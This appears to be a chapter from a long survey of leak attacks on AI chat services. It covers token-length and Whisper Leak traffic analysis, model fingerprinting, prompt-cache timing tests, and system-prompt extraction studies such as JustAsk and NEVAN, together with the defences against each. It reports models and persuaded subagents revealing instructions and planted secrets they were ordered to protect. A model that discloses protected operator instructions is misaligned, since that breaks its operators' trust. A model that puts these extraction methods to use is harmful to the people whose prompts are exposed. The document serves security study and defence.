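Weiss and colleagues expected refusals to be vulnerable too, although their data contained none. Assistants often named the subject they were declining to discuss, for example "creating content that could be used for phishing". Such a refusal can start with the same ten tokens as the one above, up to "assist with". An attacker who recognises those ten lengths only has to reconstruct the rest of the sentence, which describes what the user asked for. The version that ends in "that request" is less helpful to the user but doesn't reveal the subject to an eavesdropper.

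### The first fixes, and Whisper Leak

These results describe the services as they were in early 2024. Weiss and colleagues began contacting the affected companies that February, and most had fixed their systems within a month. Perplexity, WriteSonic, CKSource and Anthropic had not answered after six weeks of messages.

Cloudflare's fix, similar to the Wahlwort, was to add a field called "p" to each message and fill it with a string of random length. In its published example, the strings range from 2 to 37 characters, and each is the start of the alphabet, followed by digits if the string is long enough. The characters can be predictable because the encryption hides them, so only the length has to be random.

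The early fixes mostly protected the companies' own chat products, and many APIs went on sending tokens without padding. In November 2025, *Whisper Leak*, by two Microsoft researchers (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), showed that an eavesdropper could use this traffic to identify a conversation's topic without reconstructing any text. McDonald and Bar Or trained classifiers to detect whether a conversation was about the legality of money laundering. With a language model's help, they wrote 100 versions of a question on that topic and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. The classifiers used only the sizes of the encrypted messages and the time between them, and the researchers tested them on 20 wordings kept out of the training data.

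On a scale where perfect separation is 100% and guessing gets about 50%, the best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. Packet size mattered more than timing. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, sizes alone gave 98.6% and timing alone gave at most 76.7%. Scores for Google's and Amazon's models were lower, between 71% and 84%.

McDonald and Bar Or then estimated how well the attack would work for surveillance if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the target topic. For the same 17 models, they projected that an attacker who settled for catching a fifth of the target conversations would raise no false alarms. This projection rests on rather little data. For three of the OpenAI models, the share of flagged conversations that are really about the topic drops from 100% to 10.5% when the attacker tries to catch half of the target conversations instead of a fifth. A single false alarm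 among about 2,300 background questions, a fifth of the Quora collection, would produce that drop.

Even a classifier that made no mistakes on all 11,716 background questions could have an underlying false-alarm rate of about one in 4,000, or two or three in every 10,000 conversations. At that rate, more than nine in ten of its flags would be wrong. *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's announcement of the attack, acknowledges that the figures are projections and depend on the volume and variety of the data. But the classifiers kept improving as McDonald and Bar Or gave them more examples, and an attacker who watches one person for weeks can combine many weak signals.

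The classifiers may also have learned to recognise one recurring answer rather than a topic. Most of the 100 prompts ask in different words whether money laundering is illegal, and a model's answers to them are probably much alike from start to finish. McDonald and Bar Or did not test a wider range of questions about the subject, so it is unclear how well the attack would identify conversations about financial crime in general.

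The researchers notified the companies in June 2025 and collected all their main results before any fixes. OpenAI and xAI acted in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other companies declined to make changes, and several never replied. OpenAI's fix resembles Cloudflare's and puts random characters in a field named "obfuscation". The field is on by default, but developers who trust the network can switch it off to save bandwidth, according to OpenAI's programming documentation page *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*.

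### Recognising the model from its traffic

The packets of a reply can also reveal which model produced it. In September 2026, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues published a dataset of 60,000 encrypted exchanges in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They made it by sending 60 prompts to each of ten models 100 times. Their classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy, and with 92% accuracy when there were 20 candidate models. Unlike LLMmap, an earlier tool that identifies a model by questioning it and reading its answers, the classifier doesn't need readable text.

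Most of the information about which model was in use came from bursts, meaning unbroken runs of packets in one direction. Burst features alone identified the model 94% of the time, and Pouryousef and colleagues estimated that features based on burst size gave 3.02 of the 3.32 bits needed to tell ten models apart. For a given model, the smallest burst in a reply was typically the same size every time, and the ten models had eight different sizes. The researchers suspect that this burst is a fixed record in the stream, such as metadata or an end-of-reply message. The size of such a record nearly identifies the model, though it reveals nothing about the conversation.

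Recognising what the user wanted was harder. Using only the reply's packets, the classifier correctly sorted prompts into six kinds of task, such as summarising or writing code, 67% of the time, against 17% by chance. (The paper's abstract gives 76.7%, but the detailed results are lower.) Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded groups of AI agents working together. From a single agent's traffic, they could identify which of ten kinds of job the group was doing 66% to 78% of the time.

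Pouryousef and colleagues ran the models on their own server under laboratory conditions, and the attacker knew the full list of candidates and had labelled examples of each. They left padding and grouping for future work, so the results do not apply directly to services that use either. Rewording the prompts was enough to cut model identification from 93% to 70%. *Detecting Shadow AI*, a November 2026 paper on finding unapproved AI agents inside companies, similarly notes that across this line of research the observer needs a place on the network path and a trained classifier for each provider and agent, and gets only a probable answer.

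### Padding, grouping and batching

Operators can disguise the length of each message, put several tokens into one message, or hold back the reply until it is complete. The table shows what researchers have measured. The Whisper Leak scores are for versions of GPT-4o mini, which these defences protected less than they did most models. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) instead measured how often an attacker could identify which of 50 medical questions a user had asked.

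| Defence | Effect on the attack | Cost | What stays visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Score falls from 97.5% to 92.9% (McDonald and Bar Or); accuracy falls by 70% (Wei and colleagues) | Up to 8.7 times the data | Timing, number of messages, rough sizes |
| Padding every message to one fixed size | Accuracy falls by 98% (Wei and colleagues) | 230 times the data | Timing, number of messages |
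| Grouping tokens | Score falls from 98.2% to 94.8% with groups of five (McDonald and Bar Or); accuracy falls by up to 50% (Wei and colleagues) | Text appears in jumps | Length of each group, timing |
| Dummy messages | Score falls from 98.1% to 93.3% (McDonald and Bar Or) | Two to three times the traffic | Real messages, mixed with false ones |
| Batching the whole reply | Removes token lengths entirely | The user waits for the full reply | Total length, total time |

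The attack still scored 92.9% after padding, but Microsoft tested the padding on its Azure service and judged that the attack was no longer a practical risk. These findings are compatible because an attack with a high score can still produce mostly false alarms when targets are rare. In the main Whisper Leak experiment, the attack scored 93.4% against the Microsoft-hosted GPT-4o mini without padding. With one target in 10,000 conversations, an attacker trying to catch a tenth of the targets would still have been wrong about nearly 98% of the conversations flagged. That would be little help in searching a whole country's traffic. A score of 92.9% could still be useful to someone who already suspects a particular person and wants confirmation, because they start from much better odds.

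How well padding works also depends on how the model generates text. To save time, many services use speculative decoding, in which a small model or a simple rule predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all at once. Correct predictions are sent together, so predictable passages arrive in larger groups of tokens, and an observer can see where these groups occur. When Wei and colleagues padded every token to the same length, a message with three tokens was still longer than a message with one. From this pattern alone, the attacker identified the right question more than half the time, against 2% by chance. Fixed-size padding works much better because it makes every message the same length regardless of token count, but it multiplies the amount of data by 230.

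In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found the same difference between services. They tried to identify which of ten medical or legal topics a reply was about, using only the number of tokens that arrived together, which is roughly what remains when padding hides the lengths. They were right about 11% of the time for GPT-4o, barely better than chance, but 54% to 78% of the time for DeepSeek's models and others that produced several tokens at once. The GPT-4o result slightly overstates how well padding works, because the test left out the finer timing that McDonald and Bar Or used.

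Grouping tokens adds no extra data, and it seems to damage reconstruction more than topic detection. Zhang and colleagues attacked GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which mostly sent two tokens at a time, and through a chatbot that sent them one at a time. Their reconstructions of legal replies had a character-level similarity to the originals of 0.86 with single tokens and 0.49 with pairs. The score for pairs was not much better than the 0.42 that the attacker got by picking a similar reply from a prepared collection. But the attacker still identified the topic 81% of the time with pairs, compared with 89% with single tokens. In McDonald and Bar Or's simulations of grouping, sending five or more tokens per message removed most of the risk for most models. However, Alibaba's Qwen models already sent more than four tokens at a time, and the classifiers scored 99% on them.

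A defence also has to cover the whole route to the user. Many businesses build chatbots on another company's API, and the API's padding protects only the connection between that company and the business's server. The server removes the padding and usually sends the text on to the customer one token at a time. Zhang and colleagues examined seven kinds of deployment and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves. Those chatbots combined tokens and padded them into a few large packets. Zhang and colleagues knew of no API provider except Cloudflare that padded its replies, although OpenAI had introduced its obfuscation field two months earlier.

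Batching removes the token lengths, but an eavesdropper who sees only one encrypted message per reply could still pick out stock refusals by their size. The UltraChat replies that Weiss and colleagues used averaged about 220 tokens, or roughly a thousand characters, while the refusal in the example above has 48 characters. Padding each refusal to a thousand characters would add less than a kilobyte, but a refusal might still arrive sooner than a full answer, so the server would have to delay it as well.

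## Prompt caching: testing a guessed preamble by response time

In autumn 2024, seven AI companies ran services on which one customer could, in principle, send the opening of a prompt and tell from the response time whether another customer had recently sent a prompt that began the same way. Unlike the packet-size attacks, this attack targets the prompt instead of the reply and needs no access to anyone's network connection. Boilerplate is relevant because most prompts begin with it.

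### Why a repeated opening is faster

Before a chatbot's model writes anything, it processes the whole prompt and computes a set of numbers for each token. The numbers for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that begin with the same thousand tokens have the same numbers for those thousand. In prefix caching, the server stores these numbers and reuses them when a later prompt begins with the same tokens.

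The match must be exact and start at the first token. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a stored prompt that reads "The quick brown fox jumps". A new prompt reading "The quick brown fox runs" can reuse the work on the first four words, but "A quick brown fox jumps" can reuse nothing.

Prompt caching can save a lot of time and money. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) timed a small model on a prompt whose first 2,119 tokens were already cached. The first word of the reply came after 33 milliseconds, compared with 150 without the cache. OpenAI turns caching on by default and charges up to 95% less for reused tokens. Developers therefore have good reason to put their fixed instructions first and the user's question last. Simon Willison's *Prompt Caching Playground*, a tool for trying out OpenAI's cache, recommends this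 order. According to *CacheSolidarity* (2026), DeepSeek, Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi also cache the openings of prompts automatically, as do vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running models.

### A yes/no test of someone else's prompt

If customers share a cache, a fast reply to an opening that the attacker has never sent before means that somebody else sent it recently. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker could use this to check whether a supposedly leaked system prompt is genuine and in use, or whether another customer is working on a confidential document that the attacker has a copy of. The attacker needs the exact text and does not learn who sent it. The attacker also has to run the test before the cache entry is cleared. When OpenAI introduced caching, it said that it usually cleared an entry after five to ten minutes without use,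 and always within an hour.

The attacker can test each guess reliably only once, because sending the guess puts it in the cache. If the attacker sends it again, a fast reply might only reflect the first attempt.

An attacker learns very little from a fast reply to widely used boilerplate. If thousands of customers start their prompts with the public instructions of the same coding tool, that opening is nearly always in the cache. But the boilerplate can help the attacker test the private text that follows it. OpenAI's cache ignores prompts shorter than 1,024 tokens, so a private sentence would be too short to test by itself. Sun and colleagues examined 17 published preambles from the coding tools Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode. Each had at least 1,559 tokens that were the same on every run, so a prompt that starts with one passes the minimum before the private request begins.

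### Guessing one token at a time

Suppose an attacker knows how a prompt begins but not the next 20 tokens, and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Guessing all 20 at once could take 50,000²⁰ tries, or about 10⁹⁴. If the attacker can use the cache to check each token before guessing the next, it takes at most 20 × 50,000 tries, or one million.

Many caches reuse work only in complete blocks of tokens, so an attacker cannot confirm a guess one token at a time. vLLM's default block is 16 tokens, and the attacker has to get all 16 right before the response speeds up. Addagada points out that this protects only text that is entirely unknown. A bank's software might send prompts of the form "Show transactions for account <n> in <month>", where the attacker knows everything except the account number and the month. An eight-digit account number has 100 million possible values, or between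 10,000 and a million if the attacker knows the digits that identify the branch. The attacker can check one particular account number in a given month with a single request.

| What the cache confirms | Unknown tokens | Most tries needed |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 tokens together | 20 | About 10⁹⁴ |
| Each token in turn | 20 | 1 million |
| A block of 16 tokens | 16 | About 10⁷⁵ |
| A block of 16 tokens | 2 | 2.5 billion |
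| A block of 16 tokens | 1 | 50,000 |

This is probably the closest parallel in an AI system to placing a crib, although Addagada does not mention Enigma. The bombe needed a stretch of known text to run a test, and stock phrases supplied it. Here the template supplies most of the block, leaving only a few tokens to guess. The known text must also be in exactly the right place, since one extra word at the start of the prompt prevents a match. A cache hit reveals much less than a correct crib did, because it confirms only one guess about one prompt, while a crib led to a key that decrypted a whole day's messages.

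### The 2024 audit

Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and early October 2024. They collected 250 response times for prompts that could not be in the cache and 250 for prompts that might be. Each prompt was 5,000 random letters separated by spaces. To produce possible cache hits, a "victim" account sent a prompt up to 25 times, and an "attacker" account then sent a prompt with the same first 95%. The random letters ensured that no real customer's text could cause a hit, because the chance of two such prompts sharing their first 15 letters is below one in 10²⁵.

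Gu and colleagues compared the two groups with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible response time, the test calculates the share of each group that was at least that fast, then finds the largest difference between the two shares. They reported caching only if a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million times. They first used one account for both roles, then two accounts in the same organisation, and finally the accounts of two unrelated customers.

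The tests detected caching at eight providers. Seven of them shared a cache between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache belonged to an embedding model, which converts text into numbers for uses such as search, rather than to a chatbot. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation, as both companies documented. A negative result did not prove there was no cache. DeepSeek's token counts showed that it was reusing prompts, but its response times did not.

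Gu and colleagues told the providers about their findings in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. To their knowledge, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out.

The audit showed that the yes/no test worked on live services for an opening thousands of tokens long. Guessing a prompt token by token failed because Gu and colleagues could not reliably detect one extra matching token, and a single mistake ruins every later guess. They thought filling in the personal details in a known template might be easier.

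The timings also indicated that OpenAI's embedding model processes each token without using the tokens after it. Only a model of this kind can reuse cached work on an opening when the endings differ, and the timings showed such cache hits. Some embedding models work this way and others do not, and OpenAI had not said which kind it used.

### Sharing through a reseller

Many customers now reach models through a relay, a company or program that forwards their requests to several AI providers. A relay usually pays the provider from its own account, so thousands of users appear to the provider as one customer. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenRouter, a large relay, in November and December 2025. OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks kept unrelated accounts apart when Fahey used them directly, but all three reused one account's cached work for another when accessed through OpenRouter. Whenever Groq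 reported how many tokens it had reused, the count showed a cache hit, while OpenAI's counts showed one in only 4.8% of requests. The sharing stopped when each user supplied their own key for the provider. OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report and asked to see the code, but did not reply after Fahey sent an invitation.

The problem was still there in summer 2026. Sun and colleagues took 28 models from OpenRouter's most-used list and found caches shared between accounts on 12. Another 11 gave inconclusive results, one showed no sharing on the route tested, and four were not tested. They also set up five open-source relay programs, none of which tied customers to separate provider accounts by default.

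They then recovered a short secret on a live relay. One of their own accounts sent about 960 known words followed by eight secret ones, each from a list of four. There were 65,536 possible sequences (16 bits), but testing one position at a time left only 32 candidates to check. Their program got all eight words right. Instead of response times, it used the number of cached tokens reported by the service, which ran one of xAI's Grok models. At the first position, a correct guess raised that number from 1,126 to 1,127. In a separate set of response times they analysed, cache hits and misses were almost indistinguishable.

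The experiment took 258 requests, about half of them for a control run without the secret. The same procedure would need 98,370 requests with a list of 2,048 words. Two live attempts with eight candidates per word stopped early because a wrong guess in each missed the cache entirely, and the program could no longer compare the candidates. Sun and colleagues found no live service on which they could reliably extract arbitrary text. Some Grok models reported their counts only in steps of 128 tokens, which hides a single correct guess much as a large block does.

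### Reconstruction in the laboratory

Attacks that use response times work much better when the researchers run the server. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) repeated three published attacks on an SGLang server that handled one request at a time and whose cache matched single tokens. The prompts were invented medical consultations. EarlyBird, which guesses the next token from the response time, succeeded 92.4% of the time against a model with 14 billion parameters, but only 6.2% against one with 1.8 billion. The smaller model processes text so quickly that a cache hit saves very little time. InputSnatch, which tries to identify a patient's name and condition from 500 of each, found both for 59.4% of prompts on the larger model and none on the smaller. OptiLeak sends many guesses together and records which reply returns first, since SGLang serves the longest match first. It recovered 68% to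 82% of the sensitive tokens, depending on the model.

These conditions favour the attacker. EarlyBird chose from only 467 tokens, far fewer than 50,000. Gu and colleagues similarly criticised the original EarlyBird experiments for having no network delay, clearing the cache between measurements and needing more than 200 measurements per token.

### Separate caches

The simplest defence is to stop customers from sharing a cache. In August 2026, according to the manuals that Sun and colleagues consulted, OpenAI kept a separate cache for each organisation and Google's Gemini kept one for each project. Anthropic kept one for each workspace (a subdivision of an organisation) on its own API, but only one for each organisation on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. Anthropic also leaves it to developers to mark which parts of a prompt to cache, as *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) explains.

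Companies that run their own servers can use vLLM's "cache salt", a value that the server mixes into the label of a prompt's first block. Each block's label depends on the one before, so cached blocks from customers with different salts never match, even if their prompts are identical. But the server must then process the same public preamble again for every customer. In Yan and Zhang's tests, separate caches increased the typical wait for the first token by about 45% on the largest model.

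Most of the cost of giving each customer a separate cache is avoidable. If every customer's prompt starts with the same public text, a cache hit on that text reveals nothing about any customer, so the server can safely share the cache for it and keep separate caches from the first private token onwards. Sun and colleagues replayed 5,713 requests from real conversations behind public preambles and calculated that this would raise costs by 1.7% to 2.5%, while full separation would more than double them. Addagada estimates that a similar design would keep 93% of the time saved by caching a 2,000-token preamble, though nobody has measured this on a running system.

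A relay that cannot get separate caches from its provider could put a random marker, different for each customer, at the front of every prompt. Like the Wahlwort, the marker would move the predictable text out of its expected place. Sun and colleagues found that a marker took up about 17 to 24 tokens and could confuse the model. On one set of local tasks, two versions of the marker lowered the score from 100 out of 100 to 79 and 85.

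### Delaying suspicious replies

Yan and Zhang's own defence, Mirage, keeps the shared cache but hides the time it saves. It counts how many different continuations a user tries after the same sensitive opening. The first gets a reply without added delay. If a second follows soon afterwards, Mirage holds back replies until they are about as late as the slowest few per cent of cache misses. It delays every token of a reply by the same amount, because delaying only the first would make the next few arrive in a burst. The server can work on other requests during the delay.

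In the laboratory, Mirage reduced the success rate of each of the three attacks to 0.4% or less. The wait for ordinary public prompts rose only from 54.4 to 55.2 milliseconds. For a sensitive prompt under attack, it rose from about 150 to 418 milliseconds, but an honest user's first visit took the usual time.

Honest users can still look like attackers. When 64 customers shared a single allowance and asked different questions about one sensitive document, the server had to treat their questions as an attacker's search. In a separate stress test of such an allowance, Mirage delayed 93% of legitimate requests, from 25 to 87 milliseconds. Giving each user a separate allowance removed these delays in a simulation, but it would also give an attacker one undelayed guess per verified account. An attacker could also wait for the count to fall between guesses. Under idealised assumptions, this method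 found the right candidate 76.5% of the time, but Yan and Zhang consider it unrealistic because the victim's text would have to stay in the cache for hours.

Mirage changes only the timing of replies. If a service also reports how many tokens came from the cache, as the Grok service did, an attacker can use that count to test a guessed preamble without measuring response time.

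## System prompts: what has been extracted, inferred and published

In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and published a 31,881-character system prompt for it. Just over two hours later, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted 953,659 characters that reportedly came from Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reported both counts in *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026) and concluded that Anthropic had hidden more than 920,000 characters, but the two texts are not versions of the same document.

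### Why the two lengths differ

Anthropic publishes the core prompt of Claude's chat apps, which does not apply to the API. The posted text is much broader. By Phoenix's count, about 196,000 characters are rules on behaviour, memory and safety. Another 330,000 define 128 tools for the model, describing what each one does and what inputs it accepts. The remaining 428,000 are 44 manuals for particular jobs, such as filing an expense claim. The definition of one tool, which displays web applications, takes up 37,794 characters, more than the whole published prompt.

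Without the tools and manuals, the posted rules are about six times as long as the published prompt, rather than thirty times. Even that comparison is imperfect, because one prompt is for a programming tool and the other is for a chat app.

The gap between the published and posted prompts was smaller in September. Phoenix's *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026) put the published prompt for Fable 5.1 at about 27,000 characters and Pliny's posted copy, which included definitions of 46 tools, at 275,000. By November the published text had grown by less than a fifth, while the posted text had more than tripled.

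Anthropic also leaves out parts of the chat apps' prompt. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, noticed that the published prompt for Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned a tool for ending abusive conversations. When he asked the model about the tool, its reply included detailed rules for using it. According to the reply, the core prompt was followed by blocks of text for whichever features were switched on. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but the rules were not on Anthropic's page, which suggests that they came from unpublished parts of the prompt.

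### Telling a true copy from an invented one

A model asked for its instructions can invent fluent, plausible ones, so length and detail are weak evidence that an extracted prompt is real. A familiar opening is also weak evidence, because anyone can paste Anthropic's published text above an invention. Known text is more useful for checking the extraction method. If a fresh extraction reproduces the published part word for word, the model is probably copying rather than paraphrasing, and the unknown part that follows is more credible.

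Claude Code allows a much better check because it runs on the user's own computer and sends the prompt from there. Zechner (2025) recorded its requests and found the system prompt and tool definitions in them. Piebald AI (2026), a software team, takes the prompts directly from the compiled code and had tracked changes to them across 216 versions by June 2026. The code leaves blanks for details that vary between sessions, and the team expects those details to change the length by no more than about 20 tokens.

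Anthropic also exposed Claude Code's source by accident. According to *Inside Claude Code*, a version released on 30 March 2026 included a file that let readers decode more than 512,000 lines of code, and Anthropic confirmed the mistake. Recorded traffic is better evidence of what a model received, because programs often contain text for features that nobody can use yet. Recording traffic from Claude Design, another Anthropic product, requires only a browser. *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat* reports finding the system prompt and tool definitions as readable text in the writer's own session.

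Nobody in these accounts checked the 953,659 characters posted for Fable 5.2, and Phoenix quotes no confirmation from Anthropic. Phoenix says the text includes instructions for booking a restaurant by phone and renewing a prescription, which would be odd in a programming tool. The text could be genuine but come from another product, or from several. Anyone with a Claude Code account could settle much of this by recording a session.

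### Getting a model to repeat its instructions

In the best-known early case, in February 2023, a student named Kevin Liu got Microsoft's new Bing Chat to print its hidden instructions, including its internal name, Sydney. The case is unusually clear because another student obtained much the same list by a different method and Microsoft told The Verge that the rules were genuine.

By 2026, researchers were using AI agents to extract system prompts. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) first asked Claude Code for its instructions, and it disclosed 6,973 tokens. Its subagents, helper models with narrower jobs, refused the same request until Claude Code itself persuaded them. The researchers then compared one subagent's recovered prompt with the text in the program's code. The two gave the same rules in different words and scored 0.94 out of 1 for similarity in meaning.

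Their own agent, JustAsk, then tried 41 models through OpenRouter, the relay whose users turned out to share caches. It had up to 20 attempts at each model and 28 hand-written tactics, half of them for a single message and half for a longer conversation. It picked the tactic with the highest score:

score = r + √2 × √(ln N / n)

Here r is the tactic's success rate on that model, n is the number of times the agent has tried it and N is the total number of attempts. The second term favours tactics the agent has tried less often. After ten attempts, a tactic that worked three times out of five scores 0.6 + 0.96, or 1.56. One that failed on its only try scores 2.15, so the agent tries it again. The first attempt succeeded on 85% of the models.

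Zheng and colleagues report successful extraction from all 41 models. For most of them, nobody had the true prompt for comparison, so an extraction counted as successful if repeated attempts agreed, with an average similarity of at least 0.7. Only Grok produced its actual prompt word for word. Another 29% of the models gave detailed rules, and 68% gave little more than an identity and general guidelines about being helpful and avoiding harm.

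A model can repeat such guidelines from its training without having a system prompt. Some of the 41 models may not have had one, since developers who use a model through an API usually write their own system prompts. Agreement between attempts does not rule out error either. Eleven models named the wrong developer, and six of those never named the right one, however the agent asked.

The results are more convincing where the researchers had the true text to compare against. JustAsk's version of Grok's prompt had a similarity of 0.89 to the one published by Grok's developer, xAI. For two open-source programming tools, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, the scores were 0.87 and 0.67. Zheng and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.94 between agreement across attempts and similarity to a known prompt. This supports using agreement as a guide to accuracy when a system has a prompt,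 but agreement cannot establish that a prompt exists.

On Claude Sonnet 4 with a known prompt, JustAsk's tactics did not initially beat a plain request. After three attempts, the plain request scored 0.80 and JustAsk scored 0.76. JustAsk overtook it with more attempts, reaching 0.89 after ten.

Planting a secret in a system prompt lets researchers check that a model is revealing real text rather than inventing it. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes NEVAN, a project that covered 363 models on OpenRouter. The researchers put a random 16-character code in each model's system prompt, with orders never to reveal it, and counted only exact copies in a reply. Each character had 62 possible values, so the code contained about 95 bits, too many for a model to produce it by luck. An AI agent, which a researcher steered for part of the work, got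 the code from 296 of the 363 models, or 82%. Fifty models did not reveal it. The other 17 could not be tested, for example because they produced only audio or were no longer available.

Most captures took a single message. The agent usually presented the disclosure as routine work on a text, and 170 of the 300 captures (including four models released later) involved a language other than English. French accounts for 119 of them, but the agent tried French first and stopped testing each model once it revealed the code, so the totals don't establish which language works best. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi, 2026) reports a similar weakness in seven older or smaller models, which refused every direct request for protected information but often disclosed it when asked for the instructions in another format.

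The newest models did much better in NEVAN. Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and every GPT-6 model tested kept the code secret, while Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.5 revealed it. Progress was uneven even within one company's range. GPT-5 kept the code secret, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 revealed it, and GPT-5.5 kept it secret. After getting the code from the easier models, the agent held roughly 2,700 more conversations under the researcher's direction, mostly with models that had not revealed it, and got one more code.

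Serpa and colleagues counted a model as captured after one success, so the 82% is not the chance that a given request works, nor does it measure how readily models disclose text they haven't been told to protect. Fable 5.1 never gave up its code, yet Pliny posted a supposed copy of its system prompt within hours of its release. The two are compatible because a model may guard a value marked as secret while discussing the rest of its instructions freely, and a prompt can be copied from a program's traffic without the model's cooperation.

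### Working out a prompt from ordinary answers

An adversary can also infer a prompt without asking for it. Suppose several replies all name coal as the correct answer and explain what a nonrenewable resource is, and one also refers to "the options given". A reader can guess that the hidden prompt was a multiple-choice question about nonrenewable resources. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) use this example in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* to explain output2prompt, a model they trained to make such guesses.

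output2prompt is a version of T5, the model used in the packet-size attack on encrypted chats, trained to reconstruct a prompt from its replies. Its training data consisted of 30,000 known prompts and 64 replies to each from Llama 2, an openly available model. Comparing every token in 64 replies with every other would take a great deal of memory, so output2prompt processes each reply separately and then combines the results. For 64 replies of 64 tokens each, this reduces the number of token pairs from about 16.8 million to 262,144.

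output2prompt reconstructed 21% of new prompts exactly from the replies of Llama 2's chat version and 41% from those of the basic version. Using more than 64 replies hardly helped. Making the replies less random, and so less varied, lowered a standard measure of the word sequences shared by the reconstructed and original prompts from about 57 to 45 out of 100. If a model always answered in the same words, this attack would have only one reply to work from.

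These figures are for user prompts of at most 64 tokens. For system prompts, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov asked each assistant four ordinary questions about what it was and what it could do, and collected 64 short replies. They trained this version of their model on 25,000 system prompts that GPT-3.5 had written from the names and descriptions of real chatbots. It can produce at most 256 tokens, so it could not reconstruct even the 6,973 tokens that Claude Code disclosed.

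Prompts are easier for an inverter to reconstruct when they share a style. GPT-3.5 wrote the training prompts to one specification, with the same opening words and a target length of around 200 tokens, and the researchers made their main test set the same way. An inverter can learn that style once and reproduce it for every test prompt, so it only has to infer the assistant's name, purpose and particular rules from the replies. The researchers also used a small set of real prompts, which are closer to what an attacker would face, with 50 for further training and 29 for testing.

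Inferring a system prompt from a model's ordinary answers still seems to work less well than asking the model for it. In 2026, Zheng and colleagues tried a trained inverter of this kind on four models with a known prompt of 1,168 tokens. Its similarity scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.67, while JustAsk's ranged from 0.73 to 0.81. A limit like output2prompt's 256 tokens, less than a quarter of that prompt, would explain much of the difference. The inverter still has an advantage over JustAsk, because its questions look like any customer's and a filter has no basis for blocking them.

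### Testing whether a known prompt is in use

Someone who already has a prompt may only want to know whether a particular assistant is using it. A company might suspect a competitor of copying its prompt, or a researcher might want to check a leaked copy. *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (Levin et al., 2025) introduces a statistical test for this. The tester runs the same model with the known prompt, asks both assistants the same questions and compares the two groups of replies. Levin and colleagues found that even small changes to a prompt can shift the distribution of replies enough to detect.

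To compare two assistants' prompts, a tester could take five replies from each assistant, convert them to numbers that represent their meaning, and measure the distance between the two groups' averages. There are 126 ways to divide ten replies into two groups of five. If the prompts are the same, the real division has only a 1 in 126 chance (0.8%) of giving the largest distance, so if it does, the prompts probably differ. A difference between the underlying models could also cause this, so both assistants need to run on the same one. A small distance is harder to interpret, because different prompts can produce the same answers to badly chosen questions, such as what the capital of France is.

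Distinctive wording makes a suspected prompt much easier to confirm. The prompt that Anthropic published for Fable 5.1 includes a sample exchange in which a parent wants a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison sent the parent's request to the model and got almost the same reply, including the skateboarding axolotl. A model without that passage in its prompt would be very unlikely to suggest one. A rule telling the model to be helpful could not be confirmed this way, because nearly every assistant behaves as if it had one.

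### When most of the prompt is public

System prompts often share much of their text. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) and *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) give prompts for two different models that open with the same section labels and the same sentence about Anthropic's products, so anyone who has read one prompt can predict the start of the other.

Public template text can inflate leak scores when researchers measure leaks by overlap. Suppose a company's prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which 900 come from a public template and the company wrote the other 100. A person who has never used the company's assistant can submit the template and score 90% overlap.

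| What the attacker submits | Overlap with the full prompt | Private text recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The public template | 90% | None |
| The template and half of the private text | 95% | 50% |
| The private text alone | 10% | All |

The useful figure is the gain over what the attacker could have submitted without any access, since public text the attacker already knew adds nothing to the leak. If b is the overlap from public knowledge and s is the attacker's score, the share of private text recovered is (s − b) / (1 − b), provided the attacker has the public part right. With s at 0.95 and b at 0.90, this gives 0.05 / 0.10, or half.

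Scores based on meaning have the same problem, though the baseline is harder to calculate. In the output2prompt experiments on Llama 2's chat version, direct extraction requests recovered no prompt exactly, and the text they produced shared few word sequences with the originals. Its average similarity in meaning was still 0.86. Output2prompt's 0.97 is therefore less impressive than it sounds, and its exact-match rate is more informative.

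JustAsk's findings need the same correction. Zheng and colleagues say they recovered 46 prompts, including five from Claude Code. Of the 46, 96% mentioned avoiding harm, 91% being helpful and 89% being truthful. Someone who guessed those three principles for every model would usually be right without sending any messages, so the recovered prompts that contain little else reveal almost nothing specific.

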